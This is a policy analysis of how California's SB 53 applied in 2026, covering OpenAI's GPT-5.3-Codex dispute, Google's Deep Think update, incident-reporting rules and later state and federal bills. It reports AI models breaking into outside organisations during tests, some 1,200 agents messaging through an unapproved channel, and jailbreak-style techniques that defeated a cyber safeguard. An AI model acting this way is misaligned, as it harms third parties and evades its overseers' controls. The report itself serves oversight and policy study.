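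Within days, the Midas Project claimed that the release broke SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the dispute as a possible first test of the act. The group's claim concerned misalignment safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. The group did not say that OpenAI had ignored the danger of hackers misusing the model, and OpenAI had put several protections against that in place.

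#### The clause in dispute

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. What the framework requires for models used inside the company is disputed. In April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interpreted it as "probably" requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of High models. On that reading, OpenAI needed those safeguards as soon as it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity and used it widely among its staff.

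OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not think the model had such autonomy, and its spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored the bill, said he did not find the documents ambiguous. Two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, also concluded that the language was clear, according to Gallagher. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

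#### How strong the case was

OpenAI's description suggests that it did not have the safeguards. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact, and it wrote that such monitoring does not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report for internal use would require. The case therefore depends mostly on whether the framework required the safeguards.

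If OpenAI's interpretation is right, the next question is whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and had relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks done in a computer terminal, and on its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work.

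The system card also contains some evidence against OpenAI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that tested the model before release, found that it was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, and still producing new results after processing more than 50 million distinct tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The agency's experts were using the model as a tool, so this does not prove that it could work that long unsupervised, but it makes it less obvious that the model lacks long-range autonomy.

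OpenAI also treated the two uncertainties differently. It assumed the model had High cyber ability because it could not rule it out, and it already had the resulting protections ready. It concluded that the model did not have long-range autonomy, although it lacked a good test for it. Assuming otherwise would have required internal safeguards that OpenAI was still developing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first RSP, described a similar problem at Anthropic, "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions because of it.

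The Attorney General would also have to show that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework at the time. Nolan and the Midas Project both treated it that way, and OpenAI had not yet published its Frontier Governance Framework. SB 53's good-faith exemption would give OpenAI limited help, because it covers a company's statements and not its failure to follow its framework. A court might still prefer a company's reasonable interpretation of its own ambiguous text.

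OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the clause on the day of the release, which the law allowed as long as it published the new text and a justification by 7 March. Instead, it explained what it meant by the clause in a note near the end of the system card and promised clearer wording in a later version. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a company to choose its own plan, describe it honestly and follow it.

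#### What happened afterwards

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. When Gallagher discussed the case some time after 20 March, she reported no action by the state and noted that there is no independent body to settle such disputes before a release.

OpenAI then published its legal framework in May and kept the Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The new document does not tie misalignment safeguards to the cyber tier that corresponds to High, so a release like GPT-5.3-Codex would now be much harder to challenge under SB 53 unless a court decided that the older policy still counts. The Attorney General would have some basis for arguing that it does, because OpenAI wrote that the two documents "together" describe its practices.

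The dispute also shows how the law can discourage candour. The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had disclosed both the ambiguity and the limits of its monitoring. The system card also disclosed other weaknesses. Paid testers found six techniques that defeated an important cyber safeguard on all their test requests. Britain's AI Security Institute spent about ten hours developing another, which worked on 77.8% of its test requests with up to 200 attempts at each. Publishing these results helps the public. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments but does not specify how much detail to include, so a company that wanted to avoid accusations could write a much less informative summary.

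### Google's seven days

Gallagher described a case at Google that raises a different question under SB 53, though she did not present it as a breach of the act. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

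A Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The company later said it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

If she is right, and the model was above the computing threshold, a transparency report published seven days after release would have been late, because SB 53 requires one by the time the model is released. If Deep Think was still Gemini 3 Pro with a better way of using it, Google could argue that it had not substantially modified the model and owed no new report. The developer describes in its own framework how it decides what counts as a substantial modification. To check Google's decision, an outsider would need information about the model that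 only Google has.

### The summer incidents and the reporting rule

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during tests. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* says that an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and that Claude models infiltrated three outside organisations.

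These seem like events that a reporting rule should cover. The Legislature wrote in the act's findings, as AGORA reproduces them, that timely reports should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". But developers only have to report events that fit one of the act's four definitions of a critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Harm required | The summer cases |
|---|---|---|
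| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Probably more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The right kind of conduct, but no known harm on that scale |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Plausibly a loss of control, but no known injury |
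| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but it must show a materially higher catastrophic risk | Could apply |

The catastrophic risk category partly fits, because the law's definition includes a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, and a break-in that nobody ordered could well qualify. The problem is scale, since a risk normally materialises when the feared event happens, and here that event is mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. A lawyer might still argue that any harm counts if it came from a risk that could have been catastrophic.

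Under the act's rule on loss of control, a developer has to report an incident only if someone is hurt. OpenAI's own framework describes loss of control more broadly, as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that entered another company's systems without permission could meet that description without being reportable under the rule, because computer intrusions rarely injure anyone directly. They expose data, interrupt services and cost money, and the act counts financial losses only at the level of a catastrophe.

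Legislators had some reason to write the rule narrowly, since the Working Group had advised starting with a small set of harms. The rule works well enough for recording disasters but badly for warning of them, because an intrusion that harms nobody may show the same dangerous ability as one that shuts down a hospital.

#### Whether the models deceived their developers

The remaining category, deception, is the only one that does not require harm. The summer cases meet some of its conditions more clearly than others.

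The model must have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer. Breaking into Hugging Face is an attack on a third party, which is not enough by itself. A model would have deceived its developer if it told its supervisors that it had stayed within the test while it was attacking an outside company. A model that attacked a real organisation because staff had set up the test wrongly might have deceived nobody, and Anthropic described its own cases as the result of misconfigured tests.

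The OpenAI case looks more borderline. METR investigated it and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, copies of the model working on tasks, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not approved. Using it got around a control, but a court would still have to decide whether that was deceptive if the agents did not conceal it.

The law also excludes deception of the developer in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This probably does not protect either company, because a test of hacking ability is designed to elicit hacking, not deception of the developer. A company could answer that testers expect a model to try anything that might work, including tricks.

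Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. An unplanned break-in at a real company is some evidence of that, since it shows that a model can do outside the laboratory what testers had only seen it do inside. But the developer was running the test because it already knew that the model was good at hacking. The act does not say how large an increase is material.

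OpenAI therefore had to consider seriously whether to report, while Anthropic's case for not reporting looks stronger. The developer is the first to decide whether an event must be reported. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its technical report on the incident. If the attack was a critical safety incident, OpenAI had to report it within 15 days, by 4 August.

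#### Whether anyone reported them

The public cannot tell whether either company filed a report, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Engadget mentioned no report to the Office of Emergency Services and no comment from the state. That is weak evidence that nothing was filed, since a company can report confidentially and never mention it.

Hugging Face could also have reported the attack, but officials do not have to review reports from the public, even those from the victim of an attack.

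The state might learn about the incidents in other ways. If OpenAI or Anthropic reassessed the catastrophic risk from internal use after July, its regular summary to the Office of Emergency Services should have covered the new assessment, even if the intrusion was not reportable. The Attorney General could also ask whether each company had followed its framework. In its framework, OpenAI says that it runs models in isolated environments with restricted outside access by default, and commits to investigating safety incidents and fixing their causes. A failure of those protections would not by itself prove a violation, because OpenAI did not promise that they would always work.

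### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In August 2026 OpenAI's global affairs team wrote on LinkedIn that SB 53 was an "important foundation for frontier AI safety" and asked California to strengthen it. Engadget quoted two requests from the post.

OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, to prevent models from getting around a company's internal controls.

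The monitoring request directly targets what happened in July. It covers models still in training or testing and applies even if no one is killed or injured. The word "could" would also bring in failed attempts. But the definition would not cover a model that sabotaged its developer's own research without touching a third party, although this is one of the dangers that the misalignment safeguards in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute were meant to prevent.

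In the passages Engadget quoted, OpenAI asked for a duty to monitor but not for a duty to report what the monitoring found. If a developer's monitors caught a model entering a hospital's network during a test, and staff stopped it before anyone was hurt, the company would have complied with the proposed rule. The state would still have no right to a report unless the model had also deceived the developer. To require a report in such cases, legislators would also have to change the definition of a critical safety incident.

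The monitoring would require little change from OpenAI, which had already adopted something similar. OpenAI said it had begun monitoring Astra, the flagship model it started releasing in September, for risky actions and misalignment whenever the model acts on its own, including during training and evaluation. These monitors can trigger a review that interrupts the activity, whereas the monitoring OpenAI described for GPT-5.3-Codex took place after the fact. Anthropic was in much the same position in 2025, when it supported a law that required what it already did. The rule could still be worth having, since it would bind rivals that have not taken the same step and make it harder for OpenAI to stop monitoring.

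#### How large the change of position was

Engadget called the request "a surprising 180" and wrongly said that OpenAI had opposed the bill in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 that year, and Wiener did not introduce SB 53 until January 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", so a company could oppose SB 1047 and support SB 53 without contradicting itself.

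OpenAI's actual change in position is smaller but still considerable. In August 2025 it had asked Newsom to accept European or federal commitments in place of California's rules. By June 2026 it wanted a national framework based on state frontier safety laws, as it explained in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, described this as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write SB 53 and similar state laws into federal law. Two months later OpenAI was asking California itself to go further.

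Some of this is consistent with OpenAI's original goal of one set of rules for the whole country. In the LinkedIn post, it suggested that states were laying the foundation for a national standard that Congress had not provided. But a company that only wanted to avoid different rules in each state would have had little reason to ask one state for additional duties. The July incident most likely explains the timing. It had left OpenAI open to demands for much stricter rules, and the company may have proposed a limited one partly to influence what came next.

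### The enforcement record

In these accounts, the Attorney General's office responded only once, in February, when it told Nolan it would not confirm or deny an investigation. None of the accounts reports a lawsuit, a penalty or a public finding under SB 53, or any public action by the Office of Emergency Services. An investigation could be under way without anyone outside the state government knowing.

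Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted before the law took effect that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The public cases in 2026 came from a watchdog group reading published documents and from companies disclosing their own incidents. Neither method would catch a company that published little and did not disclose its incidents.

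From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce yearly anonymised summaries of incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. The law covers perhaps five to eight large developers, so officials will have to leave out many details to avoid identifying them. If the summary for 2026 recorded no incidents, readers could not tell whether the Hugging Face attack did not meet the definition of an incident or OpenAI had wrongly decided that it did not.

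## Later laws and bills that build on SB 53 or would override it

By December 2026 New York and Illinois had passed laws that, like SB 53, require safety frameworks, and California had begun to regulate outside evaluators, whose use SB 53 leaves optional. But the White House spent a year trying to stop states from making such rules, and Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden most of SB 53, which it had endorsed in 2025.

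### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and keeps the requirement for safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups the act with SB 53 and measures in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks.

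New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. If OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July 2026 instead of 4 August. Officials could use the extra twelve days to warn other likely targets, though the first report would contain less information.

New York's final law caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of what legislators had passed. The cap for a first violation is the same as California's. Three violations could cost $7 million in New York and $3 million in California, but even $7 million is only 1.4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. New York also assigned an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services mainly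 receives their reports.

Anthropic treated the RAISE Act as good news, and cited it alongside SB 53 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in the first half of 2026. It keeps SB 53's safety framework requirement and adds annual independent audits starting in 2028. Wiener had cut audits from SB 53 that would have started in 2030. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* counts Illinois with California and New York among the states that have enacted safeguards.

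The audits could matter outside Illinois because a developer has little reason to write a different framework for each state. An auditor working under the Illinois law will probably read the same document that California's Attorney General has to enforce. If the findings become public, California will get some of the outside checking that its own law lacks, at no cost. But as Gallagher pointed out for the Midas Project, an auditor can find little wrong with a company if its framework makes few commitments.

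By then, Anthropic (2026) had also proposed more than disclosure. In June it published an Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for governments, in which it wrote that "self-assessment is not enough". Within six months of a law passing, each covered developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report and say whether they disagreed with its conclusions. This goes further than a compliance audit because the evaluator judges the danger itself. On the narrower question of whether a company had followed its own framework, Illinois chose an outside check, while Anthropic proposed only that the company certify its compliance every year, with penalties for material misrepresentation.

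California returned to the subject in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405, which set rules for outside evaluators. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener thought in February that audit provisions could return under the state's next governor, but they came back, in part, sooner than he expected.

The two measures do not replace the framework duty, and they restore only part of what SB 53 lost. They set rules for who may evaluate a model and how, but do not by themselves require a company to be evaluated. SB 53 leaves that choice to each company's framework, so the new rules have the most effect on companies that have already promised outside testing, while those that promised none can carry on as before.

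Anthropic supports at least the aim in its June framework. It asks governments to publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing and make evaluators certify their independence from developers. It also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator, and suggests that an agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

### Senator Becker's proposal

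In October 2026 Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator, announced the Frontier AI Safety Act. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* reported that the bill would require major developers to devote a set percentage of their research to safety, publish what they spend, and undergo independent verification. These duties would add to SB 53's framework requirement.

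The percentage is the new idea, and it is harder to apply than it looks because it depends on what counts as safety research. Anthropic said in November that it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others would follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Alignment work would surely count. Security and safeguards are less clear, because protecting the weights also protects the company's most valuable asset, and a filter that stops abuse makes the product easier to sell. A company that counted all of this work could meet a high percentage without changing what anyone did, so verification would have to cover the definition of safety research as well as the figures.

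KALW's headline says Becker will introduce the bill, but its text says he already has. The headline is probably right, because the Legislature had finished its two-year session and would not convene again until 7 December. In early December 2026 the bill was therefore an announced proposal that no committee had heard. Anthropic filed for its stock market listing the week the bill was announced and is not known to have taken a position on it.

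### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from federal broadband money that isn't meant for building networks.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Federal law overrides state law when Congress legislates, when an agency makes a valid rule under powers Congress gave it, or when a court finds that the two conflict. The order set officials looking for such conflicts, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces what they did over the following year:

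- In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May Colorado replaced it with a lighter law before any court had ruled.
- In July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would give way wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme.

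None of this directly affected SB 53, and the Justice Department is not known to have sued California over it. SB 53 would be harder to challenge in court than the Colorado act because it mostly requires a company to publish its own plan and follow it, and there is no federal scheme on catastrophic risk for it to conflict with.

The order had more political effect on states that had not yet legislated. Utah's HB 286, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, closely copied SB 53. It used the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same 15-day deadline, and added a child protection plan for large chatbots. A House committee passed it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable", and that the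 bill died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to bring the bill back next session.

Wiener called it absurd for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do the same. Anthropic took a similar position in June, writing that without a strong federal law, states should keep full authority to legislate.

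### What Congress was considering

By mid-June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's duties on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification, and its three-year limit on state rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thought it the best federal proposal so far. But in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged that its sweeping override of state laws made it "net-negative as written". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the limit on state rules.

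In July the two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Those three areas cover nearly everything in SB 53 apart from whistleblower protection and CalCompute.

The case for one federal rulebook rests mainly on cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by CCIA's chief economist that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption he assumes. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, and SB 53, which binds perhaps five to eight developers, can account for very little of it.

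### Anthropic's draft and what it would do to SB 53

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company confirmed the same day that the draft was its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

The draft would keep the requirement that developers establish safety frameworks but make it federal. Developers would also have to publish transparency reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. The draft would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. The table shows how this would probably affect each part of SB 53.

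| Part of SB 53 | Effect of the draft | Federal replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing and following a framework | Probably overridden | A duty to have a safety framework |
| Transparency reports | Overridden | Reports on new models |
| Incident reports to the state | Overridden | Reports to the Commerce Department, including when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems |
| Confidential summaries of internal-use risk | Unclear, since they are not public disclosures | Not known |
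| Whistleblower protection | Kept | Federal protection as well |

The draft handles incidents better than SB 53 does. Its rule on broken containment would have covered the Hugging Face attack, while whether SB 53 covers it depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI. The draft would also let a court halt a lab's internal use of a dangerous model, which California cannot do.

Under the draft, California's Attorney General could no longer sue a company that skipped a test its framework promised, and the public would depend on federal officials to act. The draft would also override the Illinois audit requirement and, as first written, probably SB 813 and AB 1405.

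### Why critics saw a retreat

The newsletter thezvi collected the first reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. One commentator thought the bill would replace almost all of SB 53 and the RAISE Act with something fairly weak. Anthropic had written in June that Congress should override state law only if it enacted a rigorous regime that met or exceeded the strongest measures in the company's June framework. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that the draft failed this test because it was weaker than that framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws, for example on internal use, reporting times and the kinds of risk covered.

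Bores is largely right about the test, because Anthropic's options and the draft differ most on stopping a dangerous model. In June Anthropic listed options under which an agency could seek to bar a developer's next releases if the developer had not published its reports or its evaluator was unqualified. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

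Those figures come from SB 53, where they determine which dangers a company must plan for and write about, so a high threshold means somewhat less disclosure. The draft adds "imminent" to the same threshold and uses it to determine when anyone may intervene.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said that parts of the draft bill made him "viscerally angry" and that passing it would leave people less protected than they are now. He read one clause as stopping states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model. SB 53 includes no power to suspend models, so on his reading the bill would go well beyond overriding SB 53 and limit the general powers of state courts. The question is already relevant because eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order barring further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards.

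Bullock was less critical, crediting Anthropic with proposing "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill", which was more than other labs had done. He liked its terms on evaluators' access to information but thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdown. He was also surprised that it did not license evaluators, since they would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that business interests had outweighed the company's safety concerns.

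Bullock also suggested a motive that is not purely commercial, which is that a company that distrusts the president has reason to want shutdown orders to go through a judge. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. This motive explains the limits on federal power well enough, but not the override of state disclosure laws, which give the president nothing to abuse.

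### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered in a post that thezvi reprinted. He said the draft turned the June proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted. He wrote that any override of state law should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and should be made in exchange for a national policy stronger and broader than the states could achieve. He also said some members of Congress would not pass a bill that left the states unconstrained.

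Cimino promised to rewrite that part. The company's wording had been "not precise enough", Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The new text would make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model. That would help SB 813 and AB 1405 but do little for SB 53, because Cimino still wanted common federal standards for public disclosure of testing and for incident reporting, which are central to the California law.

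He defended a meaningful court standard for blocking models but agreed that it must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He pointed out that the thresholds came directly from California law and said it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them.

### From a ceiling to a floor

Six weeks later, in an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, took a different position and asked for federal rules that set minimum requirements and let states adopt stricter ones. He also wanted government agencies or licensed third parties to carry out mandatory tests, which addresses Bullock's complaint about licensing, and said companies should remain liable for harm even when they comply. Under such a law, SB 53 would still apply wherever it was stricter than the federal rules.

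Democrats had meanwhile won both houses of Congress in November, and they take control in January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) presented the essay against that background. Trahan had already published an outline on 19 November that rewrote the FRONTIER Act in the same way. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of the month, and Trahan had not released the full text. President Trump, who opposes strict rules, could veto whatever passes.

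A federal floor also leaves the problem of deciding whether a state law is stricter. Reporting deadlines are easy to compare. If Congress chose 72 hours, California's 15 days would give way and New York's rule could stand, and if it chose 15 days, both could. Frameworks are harder to compare. A federal law might require them to cover four topics, as Anthropic's June proposal does, and make companies certify their compliance every year. SB 53 would be stricter on topics, since it requires ten, but looser on certification, since it requires none. A court that compared the laws as a whole might keep only one of them, while a court that compared them provision by provision would keep California's ten topics and add the federal certificate.
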